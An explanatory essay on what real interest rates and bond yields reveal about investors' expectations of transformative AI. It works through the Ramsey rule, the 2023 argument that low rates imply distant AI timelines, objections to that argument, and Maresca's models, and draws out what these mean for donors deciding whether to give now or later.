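# Real interest rates and investment returns before transformative AI: should donors save or spend?

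## How interest rates, growth and the timing of gifts are connected

A real interest rate is the yearly return on safe lending after inflation. Economists tie it to how fast people expect to get richer and how likely they think they are to be around to spend the money. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did or that threatens human survival, could change both expectations. In the standard theory, people who saw it coming would have less reason to save, so real interest rates would rise before it arrived. Researchers therefore search bond markets for signs of what investors expect. Real interest rates also matter to donors, who can give now or invest the money and give more later.

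### Real rates and the bonds that show them

The interest rate on an ordinary loan or bond is nominal, meaning that it measures the return in dollars, not in what those dollars can buy. A lender who earns 5% in a year when prices rise by 3% can buy only about 2% more at the end of the year, and that 2% is the real rate. But the lender and borrower agree on the 5% before either knows what inflation will be, so anyone inferring the real rate from an ordinary bond has to estimate how much inflation investors expected.

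Inflation-linked bonds remove most of the guesswork from measuring real interest rates. The US government has sold them since 1997 as TIPS. According to TreasuryDirect's guide *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the principal rises and falls with consumer prices, and the bond pays a fixed rate on the adjusted principal. If a $1,000 bond pays 2% and prices rise by 3%, the principal becomes $1,030 and a year's interest on it is $20.60 instead of $20.

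The yield on such a bond is close to a real interest rate but not identical to it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, describe two of the differences. Investors want compensation for not knowing where rates will go (a term premium), and for holding TIPS, which are harder to sell quickly than ordinary government bonds (a liquidity premium). They think these differences are probably not too large. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, use statistical models to remove the premiums and estimate a narrower quantity, the natural rate of interest (r*), which is the short-term real rate that would hold once temporary disturbances have passed.

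Bond prices fall when yields rise, because the payments on an existing bond are fixed and a new buyer can earn a higher yield only by paying less for them. A bond that promises $1,000 in thirty years costs about $552 when the yield is 2% and about $412 when it is 3%, a drop of about a quarter. The same rise in yield lowers the price of a bond due in one year by about 1%. Even bonds that are safe from default carry this risk, and the *Investor Bulletin* on fixed-rate bonds from the SEC, the US securities regulator, includes Treasury bonds among those exposed. Most moves in yields are much smaller than a percentage point, and traders measure them in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

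### One household and one dollar

A household can spend a dollar today, or lend it at interest rate r and have 1 + r dollars next year. Money next year is worth less to the household for two reasons. First, the household is impatient and might not live to spend the money, so it discounts next year at some rate ρ. Second, it may be richer next year, in which case it would spend an extra dollar on something less pressing.

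Economists commonly write the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes an amount C as 1/C^σ. The number σ measures how fast that value drops as people get richer. With σ = 1, a household that is 2% richer values an extra dollar about 2% less; with σ = 2, about 4% less. The household is content with its plans when the dollar is worth the same to it in either year:

1/C₀^σ = [(1 + r)/(1 + ρ)] × 1/C₁^σ

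If consumption grows at rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g)C₀, and rearranging gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ. For small numbers that is very nearly

r = ρ + σg

This is the Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 article by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. The retrospective *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* quotes Ramsey's version, in which the value of a little extra consumption falls over time at a proportionate rate equal to the rate of interest.

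As an ordinary example, suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 2%. Then 1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302, so the real rate is about 3%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from the same figures in *AGI and the EMH*, the January 2023 forum post they later developed into a paper.

The 3% rate that leaves one household content becomes the market rate because other households are in the same position. If the rate were 1%, a household expecting 2% growth would want to borrow against next year's income and spend some of it now. Its neighbors would want to do the same, but they can't all borrow because somebody has to lend. They would bid the rate up to 3%, at which point they would no longer want to borrow. They want to borrow at lower rates because they prefer steady living standards, a preference called consumption smoothing. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age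 of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compares savings to apples, whose price goes up when fewer are on offer.

Firms also push interest rates up when they expect new technology to be profitable, because they borrow to invest in it. Halperin gives the example of Meta, which sold a bond of roughly $27 billion while building data centers. In a 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said he expected AI to raise business investment and lower household saving, because people who expect higher lifetime earnings save less.

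The rule is a much better guide to which way real rates should move when expectations change than to what their level should be. Chow and colleagues give a range for the usual estimates that converts to σ between 0.5 and 5 in the notation used here. With 2% growth and ρ at 1%, that range allows any real rate from 2% to 11%.

### Riches, death and plain uncertainty

Expected riches enter the rule through g. If households came to expect growth of 5% instead of 2%, the rate in the example would go from 3% to 6%. (The 2023 argument about AI used growth of 30%, which gives a rate far beyond anything in modern bond data.)

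A higher expected risk of death raises interest rates by raising ρ. Suppose people believe there is a 3% chance each year that everyone dies. A dollar lent for a year then has a 3% chance of being useless to its owner, so lenders want about three percentage points more interest. The rate again rises from 3% to 6%.

There is no record of how markets price extinction, so the evidence for this second channel comes from individuals. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where an AIDS therapy lengthened lives and people responded by saving more and spending more on schooling. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies are decent evidence that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. It is reasonable to infer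 that a shared danger would also move the interest rate of a whole economy, but the studies don't test this directly.

Growth raises the real interest rate only if people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Chow and colleagues discuss two reasons they might not. New technology may keep supplying new things worth buying, so that an extra dollar stays as useful to people as it was when they were poorer. Or people may care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, in which case a boom that lifts everyone equally would not change how much they value an extra dollar. In either case, fast growth would not change the real rate, but a risk of extinction would still raise it.

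Uncertainty works the other way. Go back to the household with σ = 1 and let it consume 100 this year. If it is sure of 102 next year, the rate is 3%. Now let next year bring either 122 or 82, with equal chances. The average is still 102, but an extra dollar is worth much more in the bad year (1/82) than in the good one (1/122), and those two values average out at about 1/98. So the household saves as though it expected to consume only 98, and the rate that leaves it content drops to about −1%. This is precautionary saving. When growth in logarithms follows a bell curve with average g and variance Var, the rule becomes

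r = ρ + σg − ½σ²Var

With σ = 1, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points lowers the rate by only 0.02 points, while one of 20 points lowers it by 2. Ordinary uncertainty about next year's economy therefore barely affects the rate, but uncertainty as wide as people have about AI could lower it noticeably. News that raises expected growth and widens the range of outcomes can raise or lower the rate.

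The effect on interest rates also depends on what sort of catastrophe people fear. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) distinguishes extinction from a disaster that leaves survivors poor. Nobody can collect on a bond after extinction, so fear of it makes bonds less attractive and raises their yields. But a safe bond still pays after a depression or a war, when people most need the money, so fear of such disasters makes safe bonds more attractive and lowers their yields.

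### Reading beliefs from prices

Inferring investors' beliefs from the prices they pay requires one more assumption, the efficient market hypothesis. This is the claim that market prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market. Chow and colleagues defend a modest form of it. They accept that the current price of anything is almost certainly wrong, but argue that nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower.

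Chow and colleagues give an example from 1954, when the economist Armen Alchian noticed that the share price of lithium producers had jumped 461% after hydrogen bomb tests, while the shares of companies producing other candidate metals had barely moved. He correctly concluded that lithium was the secret material. But some people already knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues themselves say that markets' record of forecasting over long periods still needs testing.

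They also raise a problem that Eugene Fama, the economist most associated with the hypothesis, described in 1970. Comparing a market price with the "correct" price tests both the market and the theory used to calculate the correct price. Low real rates during an AI boom might mean that investors do not expect transformative AI soon, that investors are mistaken, or that the Ramsey rule leaves out something important.

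Why bonds, when the excitement about AI is all in shares? Andrews and Farboodi start from a general formula for the price of any asset:

price = average of (M × Y)

Here Y is what the asset will pay in some future state of the world, and M is what a dollar in that state is worth to investors today. Economists call M the stochastic discount factor. For a safe bond that pays one dollar, Y is always 1, so the price is the average of M. The bond's price therefore isolates M, which is the quantity of interest because growth, extinction and uncertainty all affect it. For a share, Y is an unknown stream of profits, and a rise in the price could come from a change in Y or in M.

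In an appendix to their forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it futile to infer expectations about AI from share prices. Shares are worthless if humanity is extinct, so only scenarios in which humanity survives can raise their price. The company that builds transformative AI may not be listed on any exchange, or the state may take its profits. Even if investors were certain of a boom, its effect on share prices would be unclear, because it would raise both profits and the rate at which investors discount them. If profits grow at the same rate g as consumption, a share that pays D a year is worth D/(r − g). Under the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, so the price is D/(ρ + (σ − 1)g). Faster growth therefore lowers the price if σ is above 1, raises it if σ is below 1, and has no effect if σ is exactly 1. The usual estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1.

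"Futile" is probably too strong. A commenter on the appendix objected that chipmakers can be compared with the rest of the stock market, and noted that Nvidia had gained about 161% in under a year. Because the discount rate affects all shares, this comparison cancels out much of its effect and shows whether investors expect chipmakers to do unusually well. It cannot show whether they expect the whole economy to grow much faster, or whether they expect extinction.

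Long-dated bonds are the useful ones. Central banks steer short-term rates, and over a business cycle a real rate that is too high slows the economy, so high rates and low growth can go together. Chow and colleagues argue that this effect fades as prices and wages adjust, and that over decades growth drives rates. A 20- or 30-year yield also covers more of the period in which transformative AI might arrive.

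### The donor's question

Like a household, a donor chooses between spending now and saving, but the donor's aim is to do good. At a real return of 3%, a dollar invested now becomes $1.03 next year. Waiting helps only if that $1.03 will do more good than a dollar does today. A dollar may accomplish less next year because the people it would have helped are better off, other donors have paid for the best projects, or the danger it was meant to reduce has passed. It could also accomplish more, if research has found better projects or a critical period is about to begin. The donor gains by waiting if the good a dollar does falls by 1% a year, but loses if it falls by 5%.

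A household saves for times when it will be poor, but another commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix pointed out that donors want money in the scenarios where it is most useful, whether or not they are short of it then.

Now suppose that safe bonds pay a real 6% instead of 3%. Whether this favors waiting depends on where the extra 3% comes from. If investors expect growth of 5%, and the people the donor means to help will share in it, then (with σ = 1) a dollar will do them about 5% less good next year, which offsets nearly all of the return. If those people won't share in the growth, the donor keeps the whole 6%. If the extra return reflects a 3% yearly chance of extinction, the invested dollar has a 97% chance of becoming $1.06 and a 3% chance of becoming worthless. It is then worth about $1.03 on average, no better than before, and meanwhile the money has done nothing to reduce the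 danger. A donor can't tell from the yield alone which explanation is right. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of their study, show that extinction and the end of scarcity have identical effects on asset prices, because in both an extra dollar is worth nothing.

Investors may also have mispriced the bonds. A donor who thinks 6% is too high, because investors fear something that will not happen, has a reason to buy the bonds and wait. But if the donor thinks even 6% is too low, because investors have not grasped how close transformative AI is, there is a reason to spend sooner, and perhaps to borrow.

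## The 2023 argument that low real rates mean no transformative AI soon

In January 2023 Chow and colleagues used the Ramsey rule to work out what bond investors expected of AI. For a good outcome, they used Tom Davidson's definition of "explosive" growth, which is world output rising by at least 30% a year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. A risk of extinction would also raise it. So if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real rates should have been high, whether they expected it to go well or badly.

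Long-term interest rates were low. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022. It was below zero as late as March and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so a buyer who holds it to maturity gets back about 30% of the purchasing power paid for it. Austria had a 100-year bond that yielded less than 3% before inflation.

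Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. In the second case, they wrote, people who recognize the mistake should borrow money or bet that rates will rise. They thought the first more likely, though they offered their argument as one model to weigh among several. They were most confident about the near term, writing that the market was "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, a period that runs until the end of 2032.

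### How far a modest probability moves a yield

People would need a 31% rate if they were certain that growth was already 30%. Investors in 2022 could at most have thought a boom was likely later, and that belief would raise yields much less.

Suppose the economy will grow by 2% a year for 20 years and then by 30% a year for 10. With continuous compounding, the yearly rates can be added, so consumption multiplies by e^(0.4 + 3.0), or about 30. Steady growth of 2% would have multiplied it by e^0.6, or about 1.8. With σ = 1, an extra dollar in year 30 of the boom scenario is worth a thirtieth as much as one today, and discounting for impatience reduces that value by another quarter. A bond that pays $1,000 in year 30 is therefore worth about $25 with the boom and $407 without it. Its yield is 12.3% with the boom and 3.0% without it.

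If investors give the boom a probability p, the bond is worth the average of those two prices:

price = p × $25 + (1 − p) × $407

| Probability of the boom | Price of the bond | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $407 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $368 | 3.3% |
| 50% | $216 | 5.1% |
| 90% | $63 | 9.2% |
| 100% | $25 | 12.3% |

The boom makes the bond almost worthless, so a 10% chance of it lowers the bond's price by a little under 10%. The buyer earns that discount back over thirty years, which adds about a third of a percentage point a year to the yield. A bigger boom would hardly change this, because it could only remove the bond's last $25 of value. Extinction would remove that too, and a 10% chance of it within the thirty years adds 0.35 points. Most of the increase in yield comes at the bottom of the table, where going from 90% to certainty adds about nine times as much as going from zero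 to 10%.

A bond's yield also depends on its maturity. In this example, a ten-year bond yields 3.0% even if everyone is certain of the boom, because it matures before the boom starts.

The US 30-year real yield rose by two percentage points during 2022. Chow and colleagues thought the likely causes were inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Nobody could detect an AI effect of a third of a point in a yield that moves that much. Low yields in 2022 were good evidence that investors were not confident of a boom, but very weak evidence that they gave it less than a 10% chance.

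### Cotra's timelines in the model

Chow and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation. They replaced the single date with yearly probabilities, smoothed from a 2022 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had compared trends in computing power with the estimated processing power of the human brain. Transformative AI had a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, which adds up to about 63% over thirty years. They assumed that the economy would grow by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrived. At that point, they assumed an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30% a year and a 15% chance that humanity would die out. The 15% was a median estimate from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund.

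With no chance of transformative AI, the paper's model gave a real rate of 2.8% at every horizon. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate was 5.9%. Raising the odds of extinction from 0% to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because the bond is close to worthless in a boom anyway. Timing mattered much more. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 added 6.5 points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13. Real yields in the paper's historical data had never gone above 5%. Longer timelines had much smaller effects. A 20% chance by 2043 added 1.1 points, and a 10% chance added 0.5.

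However, the model gives a yield of 2.8% for a world without AI, 1.2 points above the actual yield of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues call this a known fault of such a simple model, which leaves out precautionary saving among other things, and they ask readers to look at the three-point difference that Cotra's timelines make. But we can observe only one yield, and to find how much of it comes from AI, we have to know what it would have been without AI. The model's 1.2-point error is larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

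The calculation makes it hard to believe that investors expected a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032. If they did, something else must have lowered yields by at least six percentage points. But the calculation can't show whether they expected a 20% chance by 2043 or no chance.

### Whether real rates have followed growth

The argument assumes that real rates rise when people expect more growth. Economists who looked for that relationship have often failed to find it. Andrews and Farboodi list several studies that found a modest or even negative one. Most of these studies used shorter-term rates or other ways of estimating inflation.

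Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answered with data from inflation-linked bonds. They compared the real yield on the last trading day of each year with average economic growth over the next ten, fifteen or twenty years. Their data began in 1999 for the US, 1985 for Britain, 1995 for Australia and 1991 for Canada, with only the ten-year comparison available for Australia and Canada. Higher yields were associated with higher growth afterwards. Taking the fitted line "far too seriously", as Chow and colleagues put it, ten-year yields at the end of 2022 implied average growth over the next decade of 2.6% a year in the US and 0.7% in Britain.

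The American data points cover little more than two separate decades because the ten-year periods overlap. The decade that starts in 1999, for example, shares nine years with the one that starts in 2000. "AGI and the EMH" acknowledges this, and also that aging populations and other slow changes probably affected rates over the same years. It includes no formal tests.

To include more countries, the paper also compares ten-year yields on ordinary bonds in 39 countries since 1954 with later growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation. Higher yields again went with faster growth. But inflation raises both, so they could move together even if real growth had no effect on real rates. The paper treats this as much weaker evidence.

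By November 2023, Chow and colleagues had better data from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. It covered ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries over about 30 years. They could now compare real rates with expected growth, which is the relationship the theory describes. They could also calculate real rates from ordinary bonds by subtracting expected inflation from the yields, and they made a further deduction for the risk of government default.

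The inflation forecasts matter because most earlier studies had estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected US inflation at 3.7%, the rate over the previous year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of that size would be large enough to hide the effect of a one-point change in expected growth. Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 points depending on the measure.

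That average is in effect an estimate of σ, and it is about half the value in the paper's model. With σ at 0.5, even if the boom in the bond example were certain, the 30-year yield would rise only from 2.0% to 6.7%. Changes in expected growth also accounted for at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. To reduce noise, the analysis excludes cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though including them doesn't change the direction of the results. The estimates therefore come from small changes in ordinary growth, and applying them to a jump of 28 percentage points is a large extrapolation.

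The November 2023 version also stated in its abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates, although the test meant to establish this was unfinished. The test used news of patents as a source of unexpected changes in growth. That version left out the calculation with Cotra's timelines and the advice to borrow or bet. The December 2024 version had a new title and repeated the causal claim in its abstract, which Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) reproduces.

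The newest version dates from June 2026. Christensen and Rudebusch cite it for the same thesis as in 2023. Andrews and Farboodi describe its evidence more cautiously, as a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. They also point to an appendix on models in which AI raises expected growth while real yields stay flat or fall.

### Longer lives and saving

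The evidence for the other half of the argument, that people save less when they expect to die sooner, still comes mostly from individuals. The study of AIDS treatment in Malawi compared places and years with access to the therapy to those without it. The Huntington's study compared people who learned of their condition at different ages. Chow and colleagues also cite a second experiment in Malawi, in which researchers corrected the beliefs of people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people responded by investing more in crops and livestock. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy was associated with a 3% increase in years of education.

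All these people could expect the world to carry on after them. Someone with Huntington's disease can still save for their children, but extinction would remove that reason too, so expecting it might reduce saving by more than these studies suggest. Surveys about nuclear war are closer to the case of extinction, but Chow and colleagues describe the results in opposite ways. In January 2023 they presented the surveys as evidence that people who feared a nuclear war saved less, and in November they said the surveys mostly showed those people saving more. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors who needed their savings.

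### Who gains, and what their money will buy

The Ramsey rule treats the whole economy as one household. But if a small group in Silicon Valley captures all the gains from AI, everyone else has as much reason to save as before. Chow and colleagues accept that this would weaken the effect on rates but doubt that it would eliminate the effect. They argue that asset prices weight investors roughly by their wealth, so the few who expected to become very rich would push up rates by trying to spend some of that wealth early. They also don't see how a whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

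The first of these replies assumes that the future winners set the price of safe bonds. The models in the authors' own later paper point to somebody else. When people face risks that they can't insure against, such as losing a job, and can't borrow freely, Chow and colleagues write the rule as

r = ρ + σg − γ

where γ depends on the risk facing whoever most wants to save. If that risk stays the same, faster growth raises the rate just as before. But an AI boom could make that person's job much less secure. Then γ rises along with g, and the rate could go either way. Caleb Maresca has built a model in which it falls: according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate drops to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. This is probably the most damaging objection, because it allows investors to believe in a boom, and to act sensibly on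 that belief, without real rates rising at all.

Investors might fear stagnation while also hoping for a boom. Chow and colleagues tested this by adding a 20% chance that growth stops for good at some point before 2053, and Cotra's timelines still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 points. The risk of stagnation matters more if investors think a boom is much less likely than Cotra did. In the bond example, a $1,000 bond is worth $741 if growth stops at once and living standards stay flat for thirty years. With a 10% chance of that and a 10% chance of the boom, the price is about $402 and the yield is back at 3.0%, because the two effects cancel out. But if the chance of the boom is 50% and the chance of stagnation is still 10%, the yield rises to 4.6%.

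In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Decker (2025) raises a different objection, that growth can mean either more of the same goods or goods that nobody could buy before. Televisions, for instance, became much better as well as cheaper. If AI mostly improves what people can buy at a given price, a dollar will benefit its owner more in the future than it does now, so people should save more and rates should fall. For example, someone who expects a treatment for aging to go on sale in twenty years has an excellent reason to save for it.

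Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concede part of this, since they accept that a steady supply of new goods could stop growth from raising rates. The forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* also raised the objection. A commenter there replied that, historically, new goods have slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer, but haven't reversed it. The survey data fit that reply. They cover three decades in which many new products appeared, and real rates still rose by half a percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. AI might invent more desirable things than people did in those decades, in which case the half-point estimate would be too high.

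### Whether people facing doom would really save less

A person who might die in a disaster has reason to spend more beforehand, because they benefit from that spending even if they don't survive to use their savings. With σ = 1 and no impatience, a person with $5 million to spend over 50 years, earning no interest, would normally spend $100,000 a year. If they learn that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years, their best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for the next five years and, if the world survives, about $91,000 a year after that. If everyone tried to do this, they would want to consume far more than the economy produces, and interest rates would rise until they no longer wanted to.

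Yet this person loses little by ignoring the news. Switching to the better plan is worth about as much as having 3% more to spend every year if the chance of extinction is 50%, but only about 0.05% more if it is 10%. Hardly anyone would rearrange their savings for 0.05%, so a modest fear of extinction could easily leave household saving unchanged. Chow and colleagues address the related worry that consumers are short-sighted. They say rates will respond anyway as long as financial markets foresee what is coming, which makes their argument depend entirely on professional investors.

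### Whether enough investors have a view

The first commenter on the January 2023 post denied that professional investors had any such foresight. Share prices reflect good forecasts of company profits because many people study companies for a living, and those who do it well get more money to trade with. The commenter thought that nothing similar had happened with AI and interest rates, and that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI. If so, a low yield is no evidence of what traders would think if they considered the question.

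People who knew the trading business partly confirmed this. A commenter who had traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said that nobody in that market talked about AI greatly raising growth, and that traders rarely considered events more than a year or two away. When someone suggested that the trading firm Jane Street employed many people who read about AI risk, another commenter replied that nobody there would use the firm's money for a bet on interest rates that might take years to pay off.

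Defenders of the post answered that investors should not stay ignorant about AI for long when so much money is at stake. Chow and colleagues put the amount at stake in US government bonds alone at about $1 trillion. But a few investors who have thought about AI may not be enough to correct prices. Suppose that investors with 1% of the money become convinced that a boom is coming and sell their long-term bonds. The price dips, and investors with the other 99%, who see no reason for the dip, buy the bonds cheaply. The price then mostly reflects what the majority believes until the minority persuades them or makes enough money to outweigh them. It is also unclear whether selling bonds would pay off in time to be useful.

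The paper's better reply is its evidence that real yields have correlated with growth over the following 10 to 20 years, which it presents as a sign that bond markets look far ahead. But growth changes slowly, so yields based only on recent growth would also have correlated with later growth. Investors who simply extend past trends would have forecast growth well in these data, and they would miss transformative AI completely.

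The commenters also argued over whether the Covid-19 pandemic showed that markets notice a disaster in time. US share prices began to crash on February 20, 2020. Two weeks earlier, one commenter's household had already been discussing what to stock up on. Another commenter defended the market with a timeline in which February 21 was the first day that at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases. On this reading, investors were waiting for proof that the virus was spreading abroad, and they still reacted about three weeks before most of the public. Even so, the episode is a poor precedent for the 2023 argument, which depends on investors reacting decades ahead and without proof.

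The puzzle remained in 2026, when it was much harder to believe that investors had never thought about AI. In the Mercatus Center interview that March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth were not yet showing up in interest rates. In Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, the economist Noah Smith considered why, if AI is about to bring growth of 20% a year, nobody is borrowing against it. He answered that markets expect significant growth but no explosion, because shortages of land and energy will limit what AI can do in the physical world. Andrews and Farboodi have found that long-term yields fell around the release of major AI models. This suggests that at least some bond investors have a view on AI, but the 2023 argument implies that good news about AI should make yields rise.

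## Two models with opposite predictions: a race for wealth and a flight to safety

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published two models of an economy that expects transformative AI. In the 2025 model, interest rates rise far above the levels that Chow and colleagues calculated, while in the 2026 model they fall. Households in both models stand to lose their wages to AI, but the models differ in how households can protect themselves.

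### A race to own capital

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, keeps most of the 2023 set-up, including a discount rate of about 1% and a jump in growth to 30% a year, but leaves out the risk of extinction. The new part concerns jobs. When the technology arrives, AI workers replace all human workers one for one, and their wages go to the households that control them. A household that owns capital k, when the average household owns K, gets a share of the AI workers proportional to

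(k/K)^λ

λ measures how strongly a household's share of AI workers depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same number of AI workers and so keeps its old income, and the model reduces to the 2023 one. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI workers, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more. Maresca doesn't specify whether the rich would get their larger share through markets or politics, but thinks λ could be well above 1.

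The number of AI workers is fixed, so one household can gain only if others lose. With λ at 1, a household that is 1% richer than its neighbors when AI arrives collects 1% more of the wages in every later year. Households discount the future so little that all those later years together count for about a hundred times as much as the current one. Even a small chance that AI arrives next year therefore justifies cutting consumption sharply now to save more. But because every household makes the same calculation, they all save more and none gets ahead, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

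To see what this does to interest rates, compare a dollar lent with a dollar spent on capital. Write u′(c) for the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes c, β for the weight on next year (0.99), and E for the average over whether AI arrives next year. A household is content with its lending when

u′(c₀) = β(1 + r_b) E[u′(c₁)]

where r_b is the interest rate on bonds. It is content with its capital when

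u′(c₀) = β E[(1 + r_k) u′(c₁)] + p × (λ/k) × W

where r_k is what machines and buildings earn after wear and tear, p is the chance that AI arrives next year, and W is the discounted value to the household of all the wages that its AI workers would earn. The last term is the prize for owning capital in time. Bonds don't count towards a household's share of AI workers, so they have no such term, and r_b has to be higher than r_k to make up for it.

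Suppose capital earns 3% and the prize is worth another 7% a year. A household would borrow at 9% to buy capital. So would every other household, and nobody would want to lend below 10%. The extra saving also adds machines, and each machine earns less as their number grows. The return on capital therefore falls while the interest rate stays high.

The Ramsey rule still holds in the model, even though rates rise when people save more. Households start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. This cuts their consumption deeply, and it then grows quickly as the new capital comes into use. A one-year rate of 10% corresponds to consumption growth of roughly 9%.

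Maresca used two forecasts of when AI would arrive, Cotra's and one from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions and gives more weight to people with good records. The Metaculus forecast puts more of the probability in the next few years. Maresca smoothed both by assuming that transformative AI needs an uncertain number of breakthroughs and that each month brings some chance of one. These are the interest rates in the first year:

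| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contest) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The contest makes lenders demand a higher rate even on a one-year loan, because they might be holding a bond instead of capital when AI arrives. Without the contest, the one-year rate hardly moves, because the borrower will probably repay the loan before any boom begins. The lender's risk is greatest when AI is likely to arrive soon, so the Metaculus forecast gives a higher rate for one year than for thirty. Most of the increase comes from having a contest at all. On Cotra's timelines, raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 6.8 percentage points to the one-year rate, and raising it from 1 to 4 adds only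 one more.

No real population would save 80% of its output, and Maresca calls these savings rates extreme. In the version without the contest, households run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. The model also assumes that every household shares the timelines of people who follow AI closely, but most people have probably never thought about when transformative AI will arrive.

Two other assumptions matter more for the direction of the result. One is that the supply of AI workers is fixed. If anyone could increase it by building another data center, a household could get more AI labor without taking it from other households. Maresca leaves that case to future research.

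The other is that only capital counts in the contest. A household with a million dollars in bonds is also rich, and might be able to exchange them for AI capital later. If bonds counted equally, lending would earn the same prize as owning machines. The one-year interest rate would then match the return on capital, and both would fall as capital accumulated. So the 10–16% rates depend on bondholders being excluded from the gains.

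### Who buys safe bonds

In Maresca's 2026 model, AI can automate most human labor, and the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth reaches 11%. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall a little at every maturity, even when the model assumes very fast adoption by companies.

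The model produces these results by separating the people who gain from AI from the people who set the price of safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards investors in risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds may own few risky assets, and their work may become less valuable, so they could consume less while the economy as a whole consumes much more. They highly value a bond that still pays when their wages are gone, so they accept a very low yield.

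*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents mostly wrote to the specification of a Federal Reserve Board economist, gives a numerical example using a related model. In the example, a sudden AI breakthrough raises total consumption by 50%, but the typical household's share of the total halves, so its own consumption falls by 25%. The household can't fully protect itself because it can't buy much of the valuable AI capital, which is held by founders and early investors or will belong to companies that don't exist yet.

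Chen uses the model to price shares, but the same household's preferences also imply a safe interest rate. If the breakthrough has probability p each year and multiplies the household's consumption by x, then

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ / [(1 − p) + p/x^σ]

With Chen's values (ρ about 4%, g at 2% and σ at 4), this gives:

| Yearly chance of the breakthrough | Effect on the household's consumption | Safe rate |
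|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.8% |
| 1%, and the household's share halves | Falls by 25% | 10.4% |
| 1%, and the household keeps its share | Rises by 50% | 13.7% |

All three rates are unrealistically high, because with σ at 4 even ordinary growth adds eight points. The differences between them are more informative. The same breakthrough, with the same effect on the whole economy, lowers the safe rate by 2.4 points if the household loses its share and raises it by 0.9 points if it doesn't. An extra dollar is worth about three times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption, so even a 1% chance of that loss makes safe bonds considerably more attractive.

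### What turns the rate up or down

The fear of losing wages can push interest rates in either direction. In Maresca's 2025 model, people with that fear can buy capital that wins them a share of the AI workers, so they want to borrow and rates rise. In the 2026 model, people who want protection buy safe bonds, and rates fall.

The predictions also depend on who expects to get richer. The households in the 2025 model are identical, so none falls behind, though each fears it will. They all expect to share fully in growth of 30%, which raises long-term rates even without the race for wealth. In the 2026 model, the people buying bonds may expect to get none of the growth.

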